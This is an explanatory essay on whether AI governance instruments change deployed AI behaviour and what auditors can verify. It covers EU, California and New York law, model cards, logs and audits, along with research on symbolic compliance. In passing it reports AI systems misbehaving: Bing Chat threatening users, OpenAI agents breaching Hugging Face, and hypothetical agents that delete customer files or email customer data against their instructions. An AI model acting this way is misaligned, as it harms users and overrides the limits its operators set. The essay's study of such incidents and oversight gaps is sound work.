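# Whether AI governance instruments change what AI systems do and what auditors can check

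## What an AI governance instrument is and what it is meant to change

An AI governance instrument is a document, data format, display or procedure that people use to steer an AI system or to let outsiders check it. Examples include the EU's main AI law (the AI Act), the model cards that developers publish with their models, the dashboards that bank staff use to monitor a chatbot, and auditors' reports. Most of these instruments rest on the assumption that writing down a duty, or a fact about a system, affects what the system does.

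An example shows why that assumption needs checking. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) describe a language model whose model card, a short document on the model and its test results, lists a hallucination rate of 3%. This means that roughly three in a hundred answers present something false as fact. After the model goes into use, the rate rises to 9%, but the card can still list 3% even if nobody lied. Model cards exist to communicate, as Paul and Nandy point out, and they cannot detect a change or stop a release. A lender that chose the model for its 3% rate would now be using one that hallucinates three times as often, and an auditor who looked only at the card would find no problem.

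The card missed the model's runtime behaviour, meaning what a deployed system outputs and does in use, as opposed to what anyone has written about it. Tests before release only approximate this behaviour. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, give several reasons: the data that reach the system shift over time, users change their habits in response to its outputs, and people find uses that nobody planned for, as they did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. An instrument can therefore succeed by improving runtime behaviour or by enabling somebody outside the company to find out what that behaviour is.

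### Four kinds of instrument

Some instruments set requirements, while others record facts, display measurements, or examine a system and the company behind it. Very few act directly on the software.

| What it does | Examples | Who writes it | Who reads it | What it can change directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets requirements | Laws | Legislatures | Company lawyers and engineers, regulators, courts | What a company may lawfully do, and what a breach costs |
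| Sets requirements | Safety frameworks, behavioural specifications | The AI developer | Its own staff, regulators, the public | The developer's decisions on testing, training and release |
| Records | Datasheets, model cards, technical documentation | Whoever built the dataset, model or system | Customers, regulators, researchers | What readers know |
| Records | Logs | Software, automatically | Engineers, investigators, auditors | Which events someone can later reconstruct |
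| Displays | Dashboards | Engineers at the company running the system, or a vendor | Operators and managers | What staff notice, and how soon |
| Examines | Audits | Internal teams, outside firms, regulators, researchers | Boards, regulators, customers, the public | What others know, and conduct only where someone can compel a repair |

The AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to manage risks, document the system, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Fines for breaching these duties run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The duties do not apply yet, because an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. They will start to apply on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products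 that EU law already regulates. A law acts on companies and the people in them, who then have to change the software.

Developers also write requirements for themselves. A safety framework is a frontier developer's published plan for testing its models for severe risks and limiting those risks ("frontier" means the most capable models of the day). A behavioural specification describes how the models should behave; OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are the best known. Developers' terms of service also set requirements, though many of these apply to the customer. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares the terms of nine AI coding tools. These terms typically give users the rights to the output and make them responsible for its errors. The products rarely display these obligations, so a programmer may see them only when opening an account.

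The two classic recording formats date from 2018. One is the datasheet, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets*. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component, however simple, comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A dataset's builders would answer questions about why it exists, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what uses suit it and who maintains it. Gebru and colleagues argued that people should write the answers by hand, because the exercise ought to make builders think while they can still change course. The finished sheet then informs the dataset's users, but Gebru and colleagues expressly did not offer it as verification or proof of what the dataset contains.

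Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, applied the idea to trained models. Their card is one or two pages long. It lists the developer and version, suitable and unsuitable uses, the test data, and the model's performance, with separate figures for groups such as older women or people with darker skin. They intended it for a wide range of readers, from engineers choosing a model to people seeking redress for what a model did to them. In one sample card, they compared two versions of a classifier for toxic comments. The earlier version handled sentences containing words like "gay" and "lesbian" badly, and they concluded that developers should update the card with each release. They also acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its author's integrity, and called it "one transparency tool among many", next to outside audits and adversarial testing. Staufer,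 Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, list ten other formats, including usage cards, audit cards and safety cases.

Unlike cards, logs are written by software, event by event. The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging throughout their lifetime. For remote biometric identification, it also requires logs to record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the Act states the purposes of logging but doesn't list minimum contents. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual entries (inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions, errors) leave out much of what goes wrong between people and systems, such as confusion over who was supposed to check an answer.

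A dashboard displays measurements while the system runs. In the model card example, a dashboard fed by regular checks on a sample of answers could have shown the rate passing 4%, then 5%, then 6%. Someone with the authority to switch the system off would still have had to look at it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a qualified party's systematic examination of a company's records, technology and claims, done to assure others that the claims are true or that the company meets a standard. An audit's value depends on audit power, meaning what the auditor can see, test, publish and bring about. Audit power in turn depends on access, data, computing resources, independence, scope and sanctions. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's own team typically has white-box access and can inspect the model's internals and training data.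 Outside firms working under contract get part of that access, and regulators get part or all of it. Academics, civil society groups and users have black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and look at the outputs. The people with the deepest access therefore tend to be the least independent. Brundage and colleagues note that even a developer that lets outsiders in can heavily influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone gets to read it.

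### The parts of a deployed AI product

A rule can bind one part of an AI product and miss another. The part that gets most of the attention is the model. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, define it as the trained parameters, or weights (the numbers that training adjusts), together with the architecture that determines how a computer applies them. Nobody uses a model by itself. The EU AI Act makes the same point in its preamble: models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface. In a bank's chatbot those components might include:

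- a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with each user's messages;
- a retrieval index, from which software picks documents relevant to the question and passes them to the model;
- tools, through which the model can query a database, run code or send an email;
- filters, which screen what goes into the model and what comes out.

An agent is a product that works through a task in many steps, with the model choosing each next step. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) stresses that the same agent may take a different route through the same task on different runs, so there is no single behaviour to approve in advance. Agents are not a separate legal category. The European Commission considers that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, so the rules for both apply.

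Different companies often supply different parts of an AI system. Under the Act, a provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, while a deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its work. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues documented run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. A firm that builds on one of these models can usually rewrite the prompt, change the tools and tighten the filters, but it doesn't own the weights. The Act divides documentation duties similarly. On Paul and Nandy's reading, the model's provider must publish a summary of the training content, and the downstream firm must document what it controls, such as the retrieval index and any data it used for further training.

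A governance instrument may miss a change in an AI system's behaviour if it covers a different part of the system from the one that was changed. In May 2025 someone altered the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the platform X, without authorisation, so that it gave a specific response on a political topic. The change violated xAI's internal policies, according to a company statement reproduced by VentureBeat. A model card for the underlying model could have remained accurate, because the change was to the system prompt.

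Sun and colleagues discuss two legal disputes of the same type. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material for profit. The developers had built the app on another company's model and argued that the capacity for sexual content lay in that model, but the court looked instead at how they had modified the system prompt and configured the safety constraints. An American settlement with the facial recognition company Clearview AI restricted access to its database of faces but not its recognition algorithm, so the company could keep selling the algorithm without the database.

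Developers' documentation has partly shifted from describing models to describing whole systems. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but has issued "system cards" since GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind kept the title "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, though that card also describes product-level safety filtering.

### Five links from requirement to revision

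A working instrument can be pictured as a chain in which a requirement leads to a control, the control changes behaviour, and the changed behaviour benefits users. When people observe failures, they revise the requirement, the control or the system.

An AI governance instrument can fail because its requirement binds the wrong party or is too vague to act on. Article 15 of the AI Act, for example, calls for "appropriate levels" of accuracy and robustness, so someone has to choose a number before an engineer can test for them. Paul and Nandy argue that if that number appears in a script without an explanation, outsiders can check the claim of compliance no better than if it were made in a PDF.

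A control is anything that acts on the system or on the people who run it, such as a filter, a withheld permission, a test that blocks release, or a manager who can refuse to sign. A requirement produces no control when it leads only to symbolic compliance, in which a company meets the requirement in form, with documents, offices or reports, but does not change the conduct it targets. The idea goes back to the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in 1977 that organisations adopt formal structures to appear legitimate, even where daily work goes on without them. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) gives examples from AI, such as advisory committees that have no veto and ethical principles that nobody enforces.

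However, an instrument that produces documentation without changing practice has not always failed. To handle the Act's duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, developers described in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) wrote down what they already did. This compliance may well be symbolic, but the users already had the information.

A control can also exist but make little difference to runtime behaviour. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent whose system prompt forbids it from emailing customer data without approval. The instruction makes such an email less likely but cannot prevent one. Removing the agent's permission to send email does prevent it, but also blocks every legitimate email. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) warns that a firm can document who owns an agent, who approved it and how staff should handle incidents, and the agent's behaviour can still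 be unsafe.

A governance instrument can change what an AI system does without helping anyone. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) argues for systems that enforce their rules with mathematical certainty, but acknowledges that such a system would faithfully enforce a bad policy. For example, a filter that blocks every question about dosage would keep a medical chatbot from stating a wrong dose, but patients who need the correct dose would have to look elsewhere.

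Revision fails when no rule requires a change after an observed failure and it is nobody's job to make one. Paul and Nandy give a second example, a chatbot that advises on creditworthiness. Three weeks after it passes its assessment, engineers rebuild the retrieval index with updated documents, and the hallucination rate rises from 4% to 9%. No new assessment follows because, on Paul and Nandy's reading, the Act requires one only after a "substantial modification", and the model's weights have not changed. The response to the Grok incident was at least partly different, because xAI published its system prompts so that outsiders could review later changes.

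Each link needs its own evidence. For example, a count of published model cards is evidence of whether companies keep records, but it doesn't show whether any chatbot has become more accurate.

### Four views

People who study these instruments disagree mostly about what makes them effective. Some think written duties change conduct, because a developer that has to document and publish what it does will examine it more closely and have more to answer for. Sceptics such as Frimpong expect mainly the appearance of compliance, with more committees and reports but the same or less control over the systems. Others hold that only rules enforced while the system runs matter. Kaptein and colleagues defend a milder version of this view, in which prompts and permissions remain useful but a policy engine, software outside the model, also checks each proposed action against coded rules. Brundage and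 colleagues argue that outsiders have good reason to trust a company's claims only if an independent auditor has had deep access to the company's unpublished information.

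## The case that written duties change what developers do

People who favour written duties believe that a developer will do more about its risks if it has to record them. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) say this is mainly because courts and the public can use a company's documents.

### From a written risk to a changed product

If an engineer reports that her company's coding agent sometimes deletes customers' files, the company can no longer plausibly deny that it knew. In American civil cases, each side can demand the other's internal documents (a procedure called discovery), so her report could reach a jury. A firm that ignored a known danger is in a much weaker position in court than one that was unaware of it, so repairing the agent may now cost less than leaving it alone. Casper and colleagues cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 California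 appeal over a Ford Pinto that caught fire after another car hit it from behind. The court upheld punitive damages, and the evidence included Ford's own crash tests, which had exposed the weakness of the fuel tank.

The same reasoning gives a company grounds to keep the engineer from writing anything down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice to businesses from the website FindLaw, which warns that an engineer's email about a design flaw may implicate the company "when a lawsuit arises". They argue that voluntary openness doesn't solve the problem, because a company can publish what flatters it and omit the rest. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft patched the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

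Under a legal duty to document, a company that records nothing breaks the law, and one that records a danger but ignores it creates evidence against itself. The safest course is therefore to record the danger and deal with it. Casper and colleagues call this the "7D effect", short for "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds". Nine of the 15 policy goals they propose are requirements to document something, such as a model's intended behaviour, its risks, or its effects after release.

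A company could still comply with a record that contains little information. Two more of the 15 goals are meant to prevent this. Authorities would get the full documents and the public a redacted version. Courts could also compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors, and a two-page risk assessment would look bad next to a rival's eighty pages of test results.

Casper and colleagues also use the argument against people who want more proof of harm before anyone regulates AI. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They argue that uncertainty about AI's risks can justify delaying a ban but is a reason to require record-keeping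 soon, because the records would reduce the uncertainty. Some object that such records could lead to stricter rules or more lawsuits. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people. That is a good answer for legislators but less reassuring for companies, because a firm that expects its records to lead to stricter rules has one more reason to record as little as possible.

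### What California, New York and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) rests on similar reasoning. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes the problem behind it as an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, while late ones may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Because AI companies have much of the technical expertise, they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies get powers to check the companies' claims.

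The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the report after vetoing SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 leaves out many of SB 1047's requirements, including annual third-party audits and the ability to shut a model down completely.

SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek penalties for a missing document, a false statement about risk, or a failure to follow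 the company's own framework.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets a shorter deadline for incident reports. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups both laws with a third, from Illinois. The Illinois law also requires annual independent audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The New York dates and figures below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

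| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act: general-purpose models | EU AI Act: high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties apply | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since 2 August 2025 | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Main documents | Safety framework; report with each new model | Safety framework | Technical documentation; summary of training content; risk assessments for the most capable models | Technical file; logs; post-market monitoring plan |
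| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", for the most capable models only | 15 days as a rule, 10 after a death |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |

In the EU, developers of general-purpose models already have to comply. They must publish the summary of training content, keep technical documentation for the authorities, and give the firms that build on their models the information they need. Those with the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European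 Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

The Council of the EU's *Timeline* confirms the later dates for high-risk systems. The postponed duties include logging and preparing a technical file that describes a system's design, testing and risk management. Providers must keep the file for ten years and the logs for at least six months.

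The start date for post-market monitoring is less clear. A provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on how the system performs for as long as it is in use. Such data might show a lender that its credit chatbot had begun to hallucinate twice as often. The duty is in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed ones, so the general starting date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply. However, the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the duty covers hardly any systems until then. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is not due until September 2027.

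Companies preparing for these duties also lack detailed standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Nobody can yet tell whether the Act's high-risk duties change what companies do, so the best evidence on written duties comes from older industries.

### Evidence from food and chemicals

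Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) studies laws that order firms to analyse their own hazards and plan against them, but leave the plan's content largely to the firm. The usual alternatives are prescribing a technology, which works badly when firms differ a lot or change quickly, and setting a target for results, which works badly when the government can't measure results cheaply. Coglianese and Lazer see the best case for planning duties where both problems occur together, as they do with frontier AI.

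They model a firm's decision in two stages. Without any law, a firm makes a plan if it expects to gain more from carrying it out than planning costs, and then carries out the plan if doing so turns out to be profitable. Some firms would profit from carrying out a plan but expect the gain to be smaller than the cost of planning, so they never make one. If the law requires these firms to plan, they will carry out the plan without being required to. The Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals relies on this. It requires companies to write plans for using less of the chemicals but not to follow the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified.

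Coglianese and Lazer think that, more often, neither planning nor carrying out the plan is profitable for the firm, and the law has to penalise failures at both stages. Penalising a firm only for ignoring its own plan can discourage it from planning, as a variant of their numerical example shows. If a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a saving of $1 million, E(M) is 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a hazard which the regulator would force the firm to fix for $2 million, E(M) falls to $100,000 − $200,000 = −$100,000, and the firm is better off not planning. Casper and colleagues worry about this incentive.

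SB 53 has penalties for both failures, but they are small. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year. Under the EU's rules, the maximum is 3% or more.

Planning duties have a fairly good record, though much of the evidence is weak. In the late 1990s the US Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry plants to identify where contamination could occur and to set limits and checks for each point. The share of samples with *Salmonella* then fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Yet when the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44 of them, mostly because the hazard analysis was incomplete. Either poor plans still did some good or something else contributed to the fall. The department's own programme of testing for *Salmonella* and *E.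 coli* against set limits, introduced alongside the planning duty, may have contributed.

Massachusetts reported that its firms used 41% less of the toxic chemicals in 1999 than in 1990. It also reported that its toxic emissions fell by more than the national average, but emissions also fell by more than the average in many other New England states without comparable laws. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that none of these before-and-after figures control for other causes.

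Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used a better design. Fourteen American states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s and the others did not, so she could compare changes at just over 31,000 manufacturing plants with and without such a duty. Plants under the laws cut the total weight of their toxic releases by more than the others and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by changing a process to produce less waste. A nationwide trend, such as cleaner technology, would have affected both groups and could not easily explain the difference. But the states chose whether to pass a law, and those that did may have differed in other ways.

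A second study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, also uses differences in when states adopted such programmes, and finds strong evidence that they can affect toxic releases. Both studies rely on the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants report their own figures. The second study cautions that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Some of the measured improvement could therefore be a change in reporting.

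### How far the comparison with AI holds

An inspector who doubts a factory's figures can take a sample from the chimney or the river, and the Department of Agriculture could swab the meat. Some AI behaviour is just as easy to sample, since anyone with an account can ask a chatbot a thousand questions and count the false answers. But SB 53 mainly covers rare and severe events, including some inside the company before a model is released. Outsiders can rarely sample those, so the regulator depends on what the developer reports.

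This weakens the analogy at the point where its supporters most rely on it. Planning duties are attractive for AI because results are hard to measure, but the evidence that these duties work comes from industries where somebody measured results. Coglianese and Lazer saw part of the problem. A planning duty is meant to draw on what only the firm's experts know, but the hazards that only those experts would spot are also the easiest for the firm to leave out of its plan.

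The wording of a reporting duty can determine whether a developer has to report a serious incident. In 2026, OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said that the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The state's law, SB 53, ties most kinds of reportable incident to death, injury or catastrophic harm, so it can exclude a serious break-in that injures nobody. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation. GovAI adds that the public learned of this and similar incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, and disclosures by AI firms and the companies their agents had breached. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) finds that the state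 laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep.

### The conditions that supporters set

None of these authors expects documents to work without readers who can act on them. Casper and colleagues argue that outside scrutiny keeps the paperwork from becoming perfunctory. In February 2025 they surveyed seven jurisdictions, including the EU, China and the United States, and found none that allowed courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its peers in the way they propose.

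They also want protection for whistleblowers, since an insider may be the only person who knows that a record is false or missing. SB 53 offers some, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text protects employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it might not cover the engineer who found the file-deleting agent.

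Liability, the middle step of the argument, is weaker in California than it might have been. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators gave up safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. People harmed by an AI system can still sue under ordinary negligence law and demand the company's records.

Coglianese and Lazer's main condition is that the regulator can tell a good plan from a bad one and punish the bad one. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors at every meat plant, but most of them lacked the expertise to judge a hazard analysis, and officials in its two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans. Singer and colleagues likewise say that California must build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure enough information about serious incidents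 reaches the government. California will have to do this faster than the meat inspectors did, because frontier developers replace their models within months.

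## The case that they mainly produce the appearance of compliance

The incomplete hazard analyses at American meat plants are about what some sociologists of organisations would expect. In their view, a company gets much of the benefit of a safety document by having one, because regulators, customers and courts seldom check more than whether the document exists. The company then has little reason to let the document change how it works. They developed this theory with hospitals, schools and employers in mind.

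### Procedures that stay apart from the work

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguish an organisation's formal structure (its departments, job titles, policies and programmes) from what its people do. They argued that organisations adopt departments and procedures to coordinate work, as most scholars assumed, but also because society has come to expect them of any responsible organisation. For example, the owner of a building puts up No Smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anybody enforces them.

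Such rules are general, while patients and pupils differ, so following a rule exactly can make the work worse. Openly refusing to follow it would damage the organisation's reputation. Meyer and Rowan argue that many organisations therefore keep the rule on paper and let staff use their own judgment, which they call decoupling. Close inspection would expose the difference, so managers avoid inspections or turn them into a formality. A hospital, for example, employs licensed doctors who use accepted procedures, but it defines its purpose as treating patients, not curing them, and tries to ignore its cure rates. Accrediting agencies and trustees accept this because accepting credentials is easier than checking results.

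An organisation can appear compliant without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan call the resulting confidence in it "in no way fraudulent", because staff who believe in an organisation often work around its ill-fitting rules to get the job done. They also expect less decoupling, meaning a smaller gap between formal rules and actual work, where outsiders can easily judge the product. A customer or a government can inspect a car and declare it defective, but can't do that with a high school graduate. Similarly, outsiders can more easily check a bank chatbot's error rate than a developer's claim that its model could not help anyone build a weapon.

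Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that more inspection often produces more paperwork. An auditor who can't judge surgery or teaching checks whether the organisation has a system for monitoring that work. Staff then spend time producing the records the auditor needs, and the auditor certifies the system. Quality-management certificates, for example, confirm that a manufacturer documents its procedures and follows them, so a firm can earn one while consistently making a mediocre product. If a scandal follows, people blame the particular auditor and call for more audits. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power recalls that critics asked what keeps this process going. His later answer is the audit trail, because the routine work of producing checkable records gradually shapes the organisation that produces them.

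### How employers' procedures became evidence in court

Companies gain much more from empty procedures when courts don't examine them. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how courts applied the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination at work but doesn't require any particular office or policy. Employers responded with antidiscrimination policies and grievance procedures, which spread until they seemed a normal part of a well-run firm. Employers' lawyers then presented these procedures to judges as signs of good faith, and many judges accepted them as such. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", meaning that the organisations a law governs help define what counts as obeying it.

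Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They recorded whether judges deferred to an employer's procedure, meaning they treated it as evidence against discrimination without seriously examining whether it worked. Deference was most likely when employees had little power and when the case depended on something nobody could observe directly, such as the employer's intent. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, found that deference rose from 20–30% of trial court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s to more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

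Their starkest example is *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a New York case from 2000. An employee said her supervisor had harassed her. The company's policy required her to complain first to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged that the policy was deficient but ruled for the company, observing that "any reasonable policy will do".

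Krieger and colleagues also estimated how deference relates to who wins, controlling for factors such as the type of claim and the judge's politics. In their basic model, each procedure that a judge deferred to has a coefficient of −1.10, which multiplies the employee's odds of winning at least part of the case by e^−1.10, or about 0.33. For an employee with the sample's average chance of 43%, one such procedure would cut the chance to about 20%. The coefficient for a procedure that the judge examined and found adequate is −1.19, so an unexamined procedure helped the employer almost as much as one that had passed an examination.

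A judge might also decide for the employer first and cite its policies afterwards. Krieger and colleagues can't rule this out, since they had only the written opinions. But they point out that the pattern also appears when they compare opinions by the same judge, and that it is strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise side with employees more often. Either way, employers who read these opinions learn that an ineffective procedure may protect them.

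Something similar could happen with the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a high-risk system built to an official European standard meets the duties that standard covers, and company employees sit on the committees that write the standards. They are included for good reasons, since engineers know what is feasible. But if authorities and courts rarely check whether systems that follow the standards actually meet those duties, companies will have helped to define their own compliance, as employers did.

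### The two gaps

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two problems that had both been called "decoupling". In a policy–practice gap, an organisation adopts a rule but doesn't carry it out, as when an employer has a grievance procedure but never investigates a complaint. In a means–ends gap, the organisation carries out the rule but the rule doesn't achieve its purpose, as when an employer puts every manager through diversity training, as promised, and women's prospects there stay the same. Krieger and colleagues cite research in which diversity training and networking programmes did little for women and minorities, which suggests that means–ends gaps are common.

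Bromley and Powell think means–ends gaps have become the more common problem, because pressure for accountability pushes organisations to do what their policies promise. They say these gaps lead organisations to add staff and systems to monitor activities whose effect nobody can see, to keep reforming themselves, and often to divert money from their main goals.

Suppose a developer runs every test in its safety plan, but the tests look nothing like how people use the model. An auditor who checks only whether the developer followed the plan will find no fault, even with access to every internal record. To find this means–ends gap, the auditor would have to measure what the model does in use.

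### From privacy programmes to audit washing

The legal scholar Ari Waldman applied Edelman's theory to technology companies in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Privacy laws use open-ended terms such as "reasonable" security, which privacy officers, lawyers and software vendors turn into impact assessments, training sessions and checklists. Engineers may still design the product with little input from the privacy staff, but the company has records to show a regulator that asks about privacy.

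Facebook's privacy assessments fit this account. Under a 2012 order from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, Facebook had to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC found the company's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica held data taken from Facebook users without their permission.

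Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu applied the argument to AI in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). Audit washing means using an inadequate audit to make a doubtful practice look acceptable, and it can happen even when the auditor makes no mistake. In January 2021 HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, announced that an outside audit had supported the fairness of its assessments. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, read the audit report and objected that it covered only one use of the software, a set of ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. A customer who saw only the announcement could easily have thought that the audit covered the software's other uses too.

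Readers seem prone to this kind of mistake. Krieger and colleagues describe experiments by Kaiser and colleagues in which people read about hypothetical employers. When the description included diversity programmes, white people and men tended to think the employer treated minorities and women fairly, even if they had also read facts showing that it disadvantaged those groups.

### Signs of symbolic compliance and how to test them

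If a governance document is mainly for show, the company will probably try to control when it applies, what it measures and who checks it, and the document will rarely require the company to give anything up. The signs in the table follow from this, but each also has an innocent explanation. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies and found that firms under identical pressure departed from their policies for different reasons. When parts of a firm responded without coordinating, some gaps between policy and practice were deliberate and others were unplanned.

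| Sign | Innocent explanation | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| The company decides whether a rule covers it | Only the company knows how it uses the software | An outsider classifies a random sample of its products again. Honest errors should go both ways, while self-serving ones lead to exemptions |
| Published figures count activities, such as staff trained or tests run | Outcomes are rare, slow to appear or expensive to measure | Whether the company already held outcome data, such as complaints or error rates, and left them out |
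| New reports overwrite old ones | The website shows only the current version | Whether the company supplies dated old versions on request, and whether bad results disappear more often than good ones |
| No finding has ever delayed a release | Engineers find and repair problems early | Dated records of failed tests, repairs and repeat tests, or a trial in which someone plants a known fault |
| The document changes to fit the system | The old text was wrong or out of date | Who approved the change, when and why, and whether edits loosen the rules more often than they tighten them |
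| The auditor depends on the company for income | Somebody has to pay, and financial auditors also take fees from the firms they audit | Whether an auditor whom a regulator picks and pays reaches the same conclusions |

Whether there is an innocent explanation for overwriting text depends on whether the text is a record or a rule. Developers should update a record when the system changes. If a chatbot's hallucination rate rises from 3% to 9%, its developer should change the figure on the model card, and it would be more suspicious if the card never changed. But a rule is supposed to constrain the system. If the same company had promised to withdraw the chatbot at 5%, then raised the limit to 10% in the week the rate reached 9%, the rule would not have constrained the system at all.

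The lack of delayed releases, which people often cite against AI developers, is weak evidence by itself. If the release process works, the records should contain a failed test, a change to the model and a pass on the same test. If the process is only for show, the test may never have failed, or someone may have moved the threshold afterwards. A safety framework so vague that no result could breach it would never delay a release either. A more direct check is for a reviewer to give the release team, without warning, a version with a defect that the tests ought to catch, to see whether anyone stops the release. The drawback is that someone senior at the company has to agree to this.

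One ordinary cause can produce several of these signs, so adding them up would be a mistake. A small company with a single overworked compliance officer might count training sessions, overwrite its old reports and hire the only auditor it knows. New York City wrote its law on automated hiring tools in a way that largely leaves employers to decide whether it covers them, so that discretion doesn't prove that any particular employer is evading the law.

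### How a symbolic procedure can become a real one

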